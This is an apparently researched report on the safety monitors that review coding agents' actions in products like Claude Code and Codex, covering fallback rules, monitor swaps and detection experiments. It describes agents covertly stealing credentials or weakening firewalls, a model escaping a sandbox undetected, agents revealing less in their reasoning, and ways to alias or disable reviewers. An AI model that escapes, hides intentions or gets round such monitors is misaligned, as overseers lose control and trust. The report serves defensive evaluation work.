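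Anthropic closed part of this gap on 6 November. In sessions with telemetry or remotely controlled settings turned off, including those behind gateways, Claude Code now asks the user or denies the action when the server can't check it, instead of falling back to its own monitor. Sessions through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds kept the old behaviour.

Users who want the named model to do the reviewing can turn off server review by setting `CLAUDE_CODE_AUTO_MODE_SERVER=0`. If they do this outside the project, the same November release prevents the project's settings files or a plugin from turning it back on. A careful user with a good replacement monitor will welcome that. But because users can turn server review off, Anthropic can promise it only for sessions where they have left it on.

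Many things can decide which model reviews an action, so Anthropic describes a way to check. The user starts a session with a debug log, has the agent run `curl https://example.com`, and looks in the log for the line that records a monitor request and its model. If the model is unexpected, another line may give the reason Claude Code ignored the setting. If the log shows no monitor request, the server may be reviewing the action. The log records what Claude Code requested, so it presumably wouldn't show whether a gateway passed the request to another model under the same name.

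#### When the monitor fails

Anthropic's error reference lists several kinds of failure, and Claude Code doesn't handle them all the same way. The table combines this reference with the rules for choosing a model. A subagent is an agent that the main one starts to do part of a task.

| What goes wrong | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| The provider doesn't offer the default monitor | Lets the session's model or an Opus model review |
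| The provider doesn't serve the model the user named | Does not run the action, and shows the same error on each retry |
| The monitor's reply is unreadable | Blocks the action |
| A separate safety filter refuses the monitor's request | Denies the action, and tells the agent that this is no judgement on it |
| The conversation is too long for the monitor and can't be shortened | Asks the user, or does not run the action if nobody is there to ask |
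| The monitor is unavailable when a subagent finishes | Delivers the subagent's report with a note to verify its work |

A mistyped monitor name stops the agent from doing anything that needs review, but if the default monitor is missing, the session's model takes over as monitor. The risk of this substitution is reduced because auto mode doesn't run in sessions on Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Haiku 4.5 or the Claude 3 models. Only a fairly short list of newer models can take over, and Anthropic could test all of them.

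The last row is the only one in which something goes ahead unreviewed, namely the subagent's report. The subagent's individual actions had already gone through the usual checks, but the main agent may still act on a misleading report. A developer who installs an unreliable monitor will see this note more often. A monitor with a short context window could also cause trouble in long sessions, because the conversation would more often be too long to check.

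Claude Code also has to make sure the action it runs is the one the monitor approved. Users can install hooks, which are scripts that run before or after a tool call and may alter it. If a hook changes an action after the server has reviewed it, Claude Code can deny the action and have the agent submit it again. This rule doesn't depend on the monitor's quality. Without it, Claude Code could run a different command from the one approved, even if the monitor judged correctly.

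#### Deleting a home directory

In September, the monitor could approve commands such as `rm -rf ~`, which deletes the user's home directory. By November, Anthropic had the harness handle the commands of this kind that it recognised. In a terminal, the harness prompts the user and denies the command if nobody answers within two minutes. After three unanswered prompts, it denies further such commands immediately. Allow rules can't approve these commands, and the monitor's verdict has no effect on them, whichever monitor the developer has installed.

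The check covers the `rm` and `rmdir` commands when their target is the root of the file system, a top-level folder, the home directory, the working directory or one of a few similar places. It also examines nested commands and short inline scripts. It catches commands whose target depends on a variable, such as `rm -rf "$DIR"/*`, because an empty variable would make the command delete everything from the root down. The command passes if the agent rewrites it so that the shell stops when the variable is empty.

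Anthropic warns that the check misses some commands, and that programs other than `rm` can delete the same folders. A missed command is handled like any other, so the monitor may be the only safeguard that could block it. The user can also set an environment variable that lets the monitor decide. After a change of monitor, the remaining guarantee is only that, with default settings, no monitor can approve a deletion that the harness recognises as critical.

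#### Network access and extensions

The sandbox makes a similar difference when the developer's agent tries to upload a script to a paste site. Sandboxed commands in Claude Code have no network access by default. The agent lists the hosts that a command needs, and the monitor reviews the command and the list together. If the monitor approves, the harness gives only that command access to those hosts. A poor monitor may well allow the upload, but that approval doesn't give later commands access to the paste site.

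Mistakes about extensions may last longer. Claude Code has extensions called mods, which can approve some actions and make their own tool calls. Since 9 November, mods that the agent writes for the user turn on without a prompt in auto mode, and a mod's own tool calls raise no permission prompt, though deny rules and organisation policy still apply to them. The monitor does check the agent's attempt to save a mod, because the harness treats the mods folder as protected. If the monitor wrongly allows the save, the mod could then run with fewer checks, so a single miss may do more harm than the miss rate suggests.

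Anthropic notes that an installed mod can still approve some calls that match a deny rule, but says that nobody can override deny rules in administrator-managed settings.

Code Mode is an option in which the agent writes a program that calls several tools. The monitor reviews the program once before it runs and doesn't see the individual tool calls, so it has fewer chances to intervene. Judging a whole program is presumably harder than judging a single command, which is a reason to choose the monitor more carefully when this option is on.

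Users can also send the monitor more commands to review. A narrow allow rule, such as one for `npm test`, normally lets the command skip review even if the agent adds an argument the user didn't anticipate. With `autoMode.classifyAllShell` set to true, Claude Code suspends all allow rules for shell commands and has the monitor review those commands, except for the critical deletions. This improves protection only if the monitor is good.

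#### The monitor's instructions

A user who keeps Anthropic's model can still change how it behaves by editing its written rules. The lists of things to block and allow each start with built-in entries, which the user keeps only by including the word `$defaults`. Leaving it out of `hard_deny`, the strictest list, removes the built-in rule against sending data out. In `soft_deny`, the omission removes every built-in rule, including those on force pushes and production deployments.

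Claude Code doesn't read these edits from a project's settings files, for the same reason that Deep Agents Code ignores a monitor named in those files. A developer also can't remove entries that the organisation's administrator has set.

### Codex

OpenAI describes its automatic reviewer, which replaces a human reviewer with a model, as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Turning it on doesn't give the agent more folders to write to, open network access or weaken protected paths. It only changes who reviews the agent's requests to exceed these limits. The same is true when one reviewing model replaces another.

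Requests to the reviewer include shell commands that need more access than the sandbox gives, blocked network connections, edits outside the permitted folders, visits to new websites, and calls to outside tools marked as needing approval. Requests to control desktop apps go straight to the user, so no reviewing model can approve them.

OpenAI's May 2026 documentation lists no setting for choosing the reviewer's model. Users see only the label `codex-auto-review`. When a user asked which model this was in the OpenAI forum thread *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, someone replied by pointing to the label in the user's screenshot. OpenAI could change the model behind the label, and users would have no easy way to tell. But OpenAI can test the new model before switching, and it is also the party making the safety promises.

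Users can, however, change the reviewer's policy. The default text is in Codex's public code. An organisation can replace the section about its own circumstances, and an individual can write a policy in a local configuration file. If the two conflict, the organisation's version takes precedence. OpenAI advises users to copy the whole default text before they edit it, presumably because anything they leave out no longer applies. Even with the model fixed, somebody on an unmanaged laptop could give OpenAI's reviewer a policy that permits nearly everything.

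Users can also dispute a single denial with the command `/approve`, which lists up to ten recent denials and lets them pick one to retry. The approval covers one retry of that exact action, which goes back to the reviewer with a note that the user has approved it. The reviewer may deny it again if the policy doesn't let users authorize that kind of action. A weaker model in this position would have to make a subtle judgment, giving weight to the user's consent while still identifying the cases where consent isn't enough.

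#### Providers without the reviewer

Aident AI reports that some Codex users who get their models from another provider seem to have no reviewer. The agent still works inside the sandbox, but its requests to act outside it fail with an error that the model `codex-auto-review` does not exist. Aident AI reports the same error for some users with ordinary developer keys, and cites four issues in Codex's public tracker (37664, 25395, 21928 and 19420).

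The evidence for this is weaker than for the rest of Codex's behaviour. Aident AI's account is second-hand, and OpenAI's page on the reviewer doesn't mention the problem. The documentation for OpenClaw, an agent project that can run Codex as its engine, provides some indirect support. It warns that a custom service isn't automatically a supported route for Codex, and refers to a "trusted-endpoint requirement for model-backed approval review". This is consistent with some providers being unable to supply the reviewer, but it doesn't confirm the error.

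If the reports are right, Codex fails closed here, unlike the early version, which fell back on the agent's own model when the preferred reviewer was unavailable. One possible explanation is that the old fallback applied when Codex had detected that the reviewer was missing, while in these cases Codex treats the model as available and only the provider rejects it.

Failing closed is safe, but it leaves the user with an agent that can't finish some of its work, and some fixes are much better than others. Aident AI recommends returning to human approval, which requires changing only the `approvals_reviewer` setting and leaves the sandbox as it was. The user should start a new task afterwards, because a running one may keep the old setting. Switching to Full Access also stops the error, but only because it removes the sandbox boundary.

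The riskiest repair is an alias, because it is hard to detect. A company that runs its own gateway can make the name `codex-auto-review` point to any chat model it has. Codex then sends that model the policy and the transcript, and enforces its answers as though they came from OpenAI's reviewer. The product's settings and the label in the logs stay the same. OpenAI evaluated its reviewer on real requests that users had approved and on dangerous cases that were partly synthetic, because its own traffic contained too few, but those results don't apply to the model behind the alias. To prevent this, OpenAI would need proof of which model had answered, since a company can still set up the alias when the model is left out of the settings menu. The trusted-endpoint requirement may be meant to provide that proof.

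### Deep Agents Code

In Deep Agents Code, the default monitor is the agent's own model, so the monitor changes whenever a user picks a different model to write code. Someone who tries out a small, cheap model for an afternoon also makes it the monitor, without touching a safety setting.

Users can run the monitor on a different model from the agent's by naming a provider and a model for it in an environment variable, in a configuration file or on the command line. The model can come from any provider whose software package is installed, so an agent from one company can have a monitor from another. Anthropic's setting doesn't allow this, because it has to name a model that the session's own provider serves.

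LangChain calls the monitor in Deep Agents Code "a security control". If the chosen monitor model's name is wrong, its credentials are missing or its provider's package isn't installed, the agent denies the actions that need review. After repeated failures it asks the user, and it never falls back to the main model.

The main model can be good enough as the default monitor and still be a poor substitute for one the user chose. A user who names a separate monitor may have done so because they didn't want the agent's model to judge its own actions. Silently returning to the main model would undo that decision, and nobody would notice because work would continue as normal. Suppose a developer sets up a monitor on a laptop and copies the configuration to a build server that lacks the provider's package. With LangChain's rule, the agent on the server stops at the first action that needs review,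 and the developer finds out about the problem the same day.

The rule covers only models that can't be loaded. None of the causes LangChain lists concern the model's ability, so the rule allows any working model.

### Hermes Agent

Of the four agents, Hermes Agent treats the monitor most like an ordinary component. The model that approves commands is one setting among many, and the documentation recommends a cheap model for this role on the grounds that expensive ones "are waste".

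That advice is reasonable if the monitor mostly sees routine commands that a simple pattern has flagged, because a small model can clear them and paying for a large one adds little. It fits less well with cases like the developer's upload, where the command is unremarkable and the monitor has to judge it by what the user asked for. Trębacz and colleagues found that stronger models were better at making that judgement. LangChain also describes a separate monitor as typically faster and cheaper, so the documentation for two of the four products nudges users towards a smaller model.

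Hermes Agent lets users choose the monitor, but it also has a blocklist that applies in every mode. A listed command doesn't run even if the monitor would have approved it or the user has switched approvals off. Claude Code's check on critical folders is similar, except that a person can still approve the deletion in a terminal. For commands that aren't on the list, the protection is as good as the model the user has picked.

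It is unclear what Hermes Agent does when the approval model fails. A mistyped model name is only an inconvenience if the agent then denies the command or asks the user, but if it lets the command through, the mistake removes the monitor and leaves only the blocklist.

### Checking the documentation

A user can test whether a product fails closed by naming a monitor model that doesn't exist, then asking the agent for a harmless action that needs review. If the action runs, the product doesn't fail closed. If it doesn't run, the user has confirmed that the product fails closed for this kind of failure, but a timeout or a garbled reply may take a different path through the code and needs a separate test. A user can learn a good deal from a few trials because the harness applies these rules in code.

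Such tests are worthwhile because products don't always behave as their documentation says. If Aident AI is right about the Codex failures, they arise from a combination of product and provider that OpenAI's page doesn't discuss. Documentation also describes only a particular version. Before version 2.1.280, Claude Code denied actions that had no server verdict but never stopped the turn, so an agent could keep trying. Before 6 November, a session behind a gateway with telemetry off could fall back to its own monitor. A company that relies on one of these behaviours needs to know which version its developers run, and a maker that promises such a behaviour should name the version.

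The developer still can't tell from this how many dangerous actions the new monitor will catch. Anthropic states that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and OpenAI states that its reviewer "is not a deterministic security guarantee". Both statements are about models the companies chose themselves. Anthropic's procedure for checking a named monitor confirms only which model received the request for `curl https://example.com`. To learn whether the cheaper model would have stopped the upload, someone has to test it on uploads it should stop.

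## Experiments on how detection changes with the monitor

Several research groups have varied the monitor's model, its instructions or the material it sees, and their results give some idea of how replacing the model affects detection.

### What makers report for their own monitors

Prompt injection, in the table below, means that an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads.

| Maker and date | Monitor's model | Test set | Recall |
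|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking, low reasoning | Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% |
| | | Prompt injection, three kinds of attack | 99.3% |
| | | Prompt injection, all kinds | 90.2% |
| | | Hard part of MonitoringBench | 96.1% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 real overeager actions | 83% |
| | | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 94.3% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Not named | 1,053 dangerous commands | 89% |
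| | | Attacks built by Apollo Research | 93% |

Recall depends on the test set, even when the model stays the same. OpenAI's recall figure is 99.3% for attempts to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data, but it falls to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the monitor mostly allowed the extra cases because it rated them as not serious enough, and that the researchers often agreed. Some of the apparent misses therefore reflect disagreement about what counts as dangerous.

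Sonnet 4.6 did worse on real cases than on synthetic ones, probably because an overeager step towards the user's goal is harder to recognise than a planted theft. It missed about nine of the 52 real actions, which is consistent with a true miss rate of roughly 9% to 30%.

For comparison with the August figure, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They were working in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than with their own files. Still, the study suggests that only a very poor monitor would catch fewer dangerous commands than a tired user.

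Trębacz and colleagues say that more powerful models did better, but they give no figures for those models. Each Anthropic figure describes a single monitor. The developer therefore cannot tell from these results how much recall a cheaper model would lose.

### Six cheaper monitors on the same attacks

*Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) tested six inexpensive models as monitors on the hard part of MonitoringBench, the benchmark on which OpenAI reports 96.1%. It contains 1,037 runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 carried out an ordinary system-administration task and, as instructed, secretly carried out a harmful one, such as stealing credentials or weakening a firewall. The benchmark's makers had refined the runs to look less suspicious to three other monitors and removed all the agent's reasoning.

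Each monitor gave every run a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Ben-Levi and colleagues then set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of a separate set of 620 harmless runs, and counted the harmful runs that scored above the threshold. Because every monitor has the same false alarm rate, a model that tends to give high scores gains no advantage.

Even with the help described below, the cheap monitors missed many attacks. Qwen3.6-Flash caught 51.8%. On a random subset of 200 harmful and 200 harmless runs, it caught 51% of the attacks, GPT-5.4-mini caught 43% and GPT-4.1-mini caught 18%. A user who wants a small, cheap monitor might consider any of the three, but the best caught nearly three times as many attacks as the worst.

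The models alone don't explain the gap between these figures and OpenAI's 96.1%, because the two groups scored the benchmark differently. OpenAI counted a run as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it, which gives the monitor many chances to catch an attack but also many chances to raise a false alarm. OpenAI's reviewer denied 0.9% of the requests that users had approved. If those requests were harmless and the errors independent, a harmless run with 50 reviewed requests would have about a 36% chance of at least one denial. Ben-Levi and colleagues, by contrast, allowed false alarms on only 5% of runs.

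#### Hints from program analysis

The help consisted of hints that ordinary software adds to the transcript. One tool links steps that touch the same file, so the monitor can see when the agent writes a script early on and runs it much later. Security scanners flag credentials and suspicious patterns. For a third kind of hint, a small model reads the user's task and lists the permitted operations, and code checks each of the agent's actions against the list. In the failing-script example, a list built from "find out why this fails" would presumably not include an upload to a public site, so the monitor would see the upload marked as outside the task.

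For five of the six monitors, hints improved recall at the 5% false alarm rate, by up to 19 percentage points for the weakest models and up to 8 for the somewhat stronger ones. Ben-Levi and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5 classify 1,200 misses by the monitors without hints. In 621, the monitor had not noticed the harmful action. In 273 it described the harm but accepted an innocent explanation, in 272 it recognised the attack but scored it too low, and in 34 it found only part of the attack. Overall, the monitors caught about a quarter of the missed attacks when given hints.

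With the hints, most of the remaining misses were failures of judgement, and few came from failing to notice the attack. Anthropic found something similar with Sonnet 4.6, a stronger monitor, which usually recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. A maker that expects users to install weak monitors can therefore recover some of the lost detection by having the harness point things out, but the weak model still has to judge what they mean.

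The monitors also worked in two stages, following a design by Arike and colleagues. One model call read the whole run and picked out suspicious steps, and another scored only those steps. Performance was measured by how well the scores separated harmful from harmless runs. Upgrading only the scoring stage from GPT-4.1-mini to Qwen3.6-Flash closed 84% of the gap between using GPT-4.1-mini for both stages and using Qwen for both. Upgrading only the reading stage closed 21%. With GPT-5.4-mini as the stronger model, the figures were 91% for scoring and slightly below zero for reading. If a product splits its monitor this way, a user can probably use a weaker model for reading without making detection much worse, but the choice of scoring model matters a great deal.

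Replacing one of the helper models caused a simpler failure. Several strong models failed to produce usable lists of permitted operations, although GPT-4.1-mini could, so a more capable model may not be able to replace a weaker one.

### Evidence that monitors leave unused

In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) reports an experiment in which the monitor's capability made no detectable difference. The monitors had to judge whether an assistant serving many customers had leaked one customer's data to another. In each case, a customer asked for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant gave one. The monitor saw the exchange and either approved or blocked it.

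Xu first works out the best score any monitor could get. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of transcripts when nothing leaks and $P_1$ the distribution when something does. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks blocked and the share of clean transcripts approved, so guessing gives 50%. If the monitor approves the transcripts in a set $A$, its balanced accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[P_0(A) + 1 - P_1(A)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P_0(A) - P_1(A)\big] \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1).$$

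TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of transcripts. If a leaked address looks just like the customer's own, TV is 0 and no monitor, however capable, can score above 50%. A perfect score is possible when TV is 1, which means leaks and clean replies never look alike.

Xu built cases across this range by varying how often the leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type in "your delivery address is O+". When every leaked value was of the wrong kind, a 20-line program scored 100%. The nine language models averaged 60.9%, 39.1 points below the program, and the best reached 70%. The models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Xu found no detectable relation between a model's capability and how far it fell below the program.

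The cause was mostly a missing instruction. When seven of the models were retested with one added sentence asking whether the stated value was the right kind for the field, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap. In the control cases, where leaks are invisible, they stayed at chance, as the bound requires.

Xu also separated the effect of instructions from that of information. The table shows average balanced accuracy when leaks are invisible in a single transcript. A "second run" repeats the same request with a different customer's data on the server, so a changed reply indicates a leak.

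| What the monitor has | No comparison rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| A real second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's true stored value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

In the top right cell, Xu told the models to imagine the second run and compare it with the first. The instruction made no difference, because the imagined value matched the true one only 1.2% of the time. Models given the true value but no rule often failed to use the value. When given both the value and the rule, all six models got every case right.

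The same comparison rule worked less evenly on another task, in which the monitors had to decide whether an assistant was just agreeing with the user's opinion. They also received a second run in which the user took the opposite view. With the rule, the models averaged 83.9%, but individual scores ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o-mini, which had scored in the high nineties on leaks, performed at chance. GPT-4o scored 99% without the rule and 89% with it. A monitor that passes a test on one kind of violation may therefore need a separate test for another kind.

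Session length divided the models in a similar way. As sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns, detection held steady or improved for five of the seven monitors with a second run and the rule, but fell by as much as 39 points for the other two. Average detection declined smoothly, though no individual monitor followed that pattern.

Xu's title, which attributes the shortfall to something other than capability, is a little too strong. With nine models, only a very strong relation to capability would have reached statistical significance, and Xu leaves open whether capability explains the 16.2-point shortfall that remained after the sentence was added. The cases are also simple and artificial, and the models were old by late 2026. Still, the experiment shows that a monitor can have all the information it needs and fail because it wasn't told what to check.

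Anyone who has a language model write or check the cases for requalifying a new monitor should look mechanically for patterns that hint at the answer. In an earlier version of the study, Xu wrote the test values by hand, and two leading language models judged all 40 sets fair. A simple statistical test showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance without understanding anything. Fixing this overturned three of Xu's findings.

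### What the monitor gets to see

In Xu's experiment, a second run helped most when the monitor also had a rule for using it. Anthropic's monitor did worse when it was given the agent's own prose and tool outputs, but Anthropic improved it between the spring and August mainly by giving it rules on handling data and facts about the environment, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains uncommitted work.

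Apollo Research, an AI safety company, measured the effect of the changes by planting synthetic attacks in real coding sessions. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the monitor caught about half of those it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught. The synthetic attacks are more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted, so the 7% miss rate doesn't apply to normal work.

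The two results are compatible because the material comes from different sources. The agent writes its own prose, but that prose can't change a fact that the harness looks up, such as whether a repository is public. Program-analysis hints are mostly facts of this sort, which may be why even weak monitors could benefit from them.

*No One Monitor Fits All* also found that more context can make detection worse. It compares five models as monitors on two types of agent task, using five strategies, including interrogation and debate. In tasks where an agent exploited flaws in how its work was scored, the agent's reasoning could mislead the judge. The best strategy on average across the models was a blind debate, in which the judge reads the debaters' arguments but not the record of what the agent did.

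The average is a poor guide to how a particular model will perform, however. GPT-5 did well by reading the record directly. Blind debate raised GPT-4o's AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, by 0.31. This is a very large gain, since 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No strategy raised GPT-4o-mini's AUC by as much. Someone who replaces GPT-5 with GPT-4o in a harness built for direct reading would therefore not get GPT-4o's best performance.

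Individual hints also helped some monitors and hurt others. Ben-Levi and colleagues removed one component at a time on the subset of 400 runs. Without the graph linking related steps, recall fell from 51% to 44% for Qwen3.6-Flash but rose from 43% to 51% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 18% to 28% for GPT-4.1-mini. With so few runs, these differences may be partly due to chance. Even so, a maker who tunes the transcript for one monitor can't assume it suits another.

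A monitor's accuracy depends on the amount of material it reads as well as the kind. Ben-Levi and colleagues cite Martin and Roger (2026), who found that monitors become less accurate as more harmless context surrounds a dangerous action. Test cases that each contain a single command would miss this problem, so a developer who works in day-long sessions needs test cases of similar length.

Detection also depends on how much of each reply the monitor is told to compare. When replies had a second place where data might leak, Xu told the monitors to compare either only the requested detail or everything. With the narrow instruction, they caught 99.7% of leaks in the requested detail but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere, and flagged 0.9% of clean replies. With the broad instruction, they caught 90.4% of leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of clean replies. GPT-4o didn't apply the broad instruction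 literally, and it caught 40% of leaks elsewhere and flagged 6% of clean replies.

### Instructions written for another model

If the best instructions depend on the model, a harness that keeps its policy text after a swap may give the new monitor the wrong ones. Ben-Levi and colleagues ran the clearest test of this. They added a description of how the agent might try to deceive the monitor and wrote it in three tones. The table shows recall at a 5% false alarm rate on the 400 runs, and every condition included the hints from program analysis.

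| Description of the threat | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3.6-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 51% | 43% |
| Neutral | 31% | 47% | 42% |
| Measured | 16% | 58% | 54% |
| Sceptical | 14% | 56% | 60% |

The sceptical wording is the best of the four for GPT-5.4-mini and the worst for GPT-4.1-mini. A maker who tuned the prompt on GPT-5.4-mini would have chosen it, and a user who then switched to GPT-4.1-mini would have got 14% recall from a model that could reach 31% with a different prompt. The wording also changes the ranking of the two better monitors, with Qwen3.6-Flash eight points ahead of GPT-5.4-mini when there is no description and four points behind with the sceptical one.

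GPT-4.1-mini caught fewer attacks with the sceptical wording than with the neutral one, even though its AUC barely changed (0.71 against 0.72), meaning it was about equally good at ranking harmful runs above harmless ones. The sceptical wording probably led it to give some harmless runs very high scores, which raised the 5% threshold and left more attacks below it. Ben-Levi and colleagues reset the threshold for every condition. In a product with a fixed cut-off, the same change would probably cause more false alarms instead.

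As a rough estimate from these twelve figures, a standard analysis of variance attributes about 85% of the variation in recall to the model and 2% to the average effect of the wording. The other 13% reflects chance and how well particular wordings suit particular models. Without GPT-4.1-mini, by far the weakest of the three models, the wording accounts for about 81% of the variation and the model for 7%.

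The calculation is crude because each figure rests on only 200 attacks. A recall near 50% is uncertain by about seven points either way, so the small reversal between Qwen3.6-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini could be chance. Still, the calculation suggests that the hypothesis about prompts is only partly right. How well a prompt suits a model matters, and it can outweigh the difference between two models of similar strength. But it doesn't make up for a weak model, since GPT-4.1-mini does worse with its best wording than either of the others does with its worst.

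Models also differ in how they treat a flawed instruction. Xu told seven monitors to block whenever two replies to the same request differed at all, a rule that is useless if the assistant rephrases its answers each time. Six of the models silently corrected for this by comparing only the stated values. Qwen-72B applied the rule literally and scored 55%, close to chance. A product's policy could contain a similar error that the original monitor had always corrected for, and the maker might discover it only when a user installs a model that follows the policy more literally.

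The monitors had a similar problem when the evidence was insufficient. When Xu offered them a "cannot verify" option on cases that nobody could decide, they chose it only 12.6% of the time on average. Otherwise they defaulted to their usual verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of leaks, and Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of clean replies. The harness can fail closed when a monitor chooses "cannot verify", but most of these models rarely did.

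### Why studies disagree about capability

Trębacz and colleagues found that stronger models were better monitors, and the differences among Ben-Levi and colleagues' three models are large. Xu found no such pattern. Part of the disagreement comes from what the monitors had to do. Xu divides a monitor's errors into three parts:

- errors that no monitor could avoid, because harmful and harmless cases look the same in the transcript
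- errors from lacking the background knowledge that would tell them apart
- errors from failing to use what the monitor sees and knows

A stronger model can't reduce the first part. If the transcript doesn't reveal whether the paste site belongs to the developer's employer, every monitor has to guess. The second part should shrink with capability, to the extent that stronger models know more about commands and services. The third part depends on the task. Any of Xu's models can easily check that an address isn't a blood type once somebody mentions it, so a sentence of instruction helps more than a better model. One would expect a stronger model to help more with judging whether "clean up the PR" permits the agent to overwrite a branch's history. Anthropic tried to fix such misses by rewriting the prompt and found no change that did more good than harm.

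The choice of score also matters. Xu's monitors returned only "approve" or "block", and several of the leading models gave the same answer almost every time, which yields a balanced accuracy of about 50% however well the model understands the case. Ben-Levi and colleagues used graded scores and adjusted the threshold, so a model that was merely too suspicious or too trusting could still do well. A yes-or-no test can therefore miss differences in ability that a graded test would detect, but it is more relevant to a product whose monitor can only approve or block.

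Results also conflict over which monitors are easiest to help. *No One Monitor Fits All* reports that its strategies disproportionately helped stronger models, whereas hints from program analysis raised recall most for the weakest. One plausible reason is that a weak model is bad at weighing the competing arguments in a debate, while a hint gives it part of the analysis. If that is right, makers who support weak monitors should work on the harness's own analysis before adding more elaborate discussion between models.

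General capability is an imperfect measure of monitoring skill. *Training Deliberative Monitors for Black-Box Scheming Detection* reports that training Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, specifically to detect agents that covertly pursue other goals made it better at this than Gemini 2.5 Pro and several small commercial models that had only been prompted. Even one model can yield quite different monitors. *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* describes twelve monitors built from GPT-4.1-mini through prompting and fine-tuning. The best combination of three different monitors improved detection 2.4 times as much as three identical copies did.

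For the developer with the failing script, the difference in strength between the old and new models probably matters most. Switching to a much weaker model is likely to reduce recall considerably, and better wording will recover only some of the loss. Between models of similar strength, adapting the policy and the transcript to the new model may matter more than which one the developer picks. The developer can't predict recall from a model's name or its rank on general benchmarks in either case.

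### When the agent is upgraded

Every figure above also depends on the agent being monitored, so a monitor's recall can change even when the monitor stays the same. Anthropic's 52 real cases come from sessions before the spring of 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the attacks in MonitoringBench. Later agents may overstep in ways that are harder to recognise.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has been tracking this in its pre-release tests of models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as how well monitors can catch a particular AI system. The accompanying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

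One of the tests asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, gives the figures. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off the monitor in 45% of the attempts it actually made. For earlier models the share was below 15%. AISI's most recent test subject, an unnamed model code-named DERWENT, reached 32%.

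The 45% figure overstates the risk from this model in ordinary use. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. But the rise from 15% to 45% matters to anyone relying on an old recall figure, because if the monitor was the same throughout, a change in the agent at least tripled the monitor's miss rate on these attempts.

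According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitors that read an agent's written reasoning, its chain of thought, can be far more effective than monitors that see only its actions and outputs. The paper behind it, *Monitoring Monitorability*, uses GPT-5 Thinking at high effort as the monitor and multiplies the share of misbehaviour it catches by the share of good behaviour it correctly passes. A monitor that catches 90% and correctly passes 90% scores 0.81, and one that flags everything scores zero. Because the monitor is the same for every agent, differences between agents' scores reflect how much their reasoning reveals.

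Newer agents reveal less to monitors. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra describes a decrease in incriminating information in the model's reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, quote Google DeepMind as finding its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though its reasoning remains legible. One cause is that models need to write less down. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra can solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about six minutes. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) cites other 2026 work that found more capable models less monitorable in this sense.

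A better monitor can't make up for information the agent never writes down. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) therefore argues for training agents to include more of what drives their decisions in their reasoning, as well as improving monitors.

The decline weakens a safeguard that was meant to complement the monitors in Codex and Claude Code. It doesn't directly affect the monitors themselves, because neither reads the agent's hidden reasoning. Trębacz and colleagues say their reviewer doesn't protect against an agent that strategically hides its intentions, and they recommend monitoring the chain of thought for that purpose.

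An upgrade can also make the user safer while the monitor gets worse, if the new agent attempts fewer harmful things. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, a testing company, agents faced 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attacks on each of three Claude models succeeded. But without the monitor or any other added safeguard, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, less than once in 720 attacks. The monitor had almost nothing to stop, so the perfect result is little evidence of its quality.

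OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol left more attacks for its safeguards to stop. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with Full Access and 5.83% with Auto-review. The reviewer and the sandbox together produced this reduction of about 69%. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards, so the figure may be out of date. A developer who combined one company's agent with another's monitor couldn't predict the result from either company's figures.

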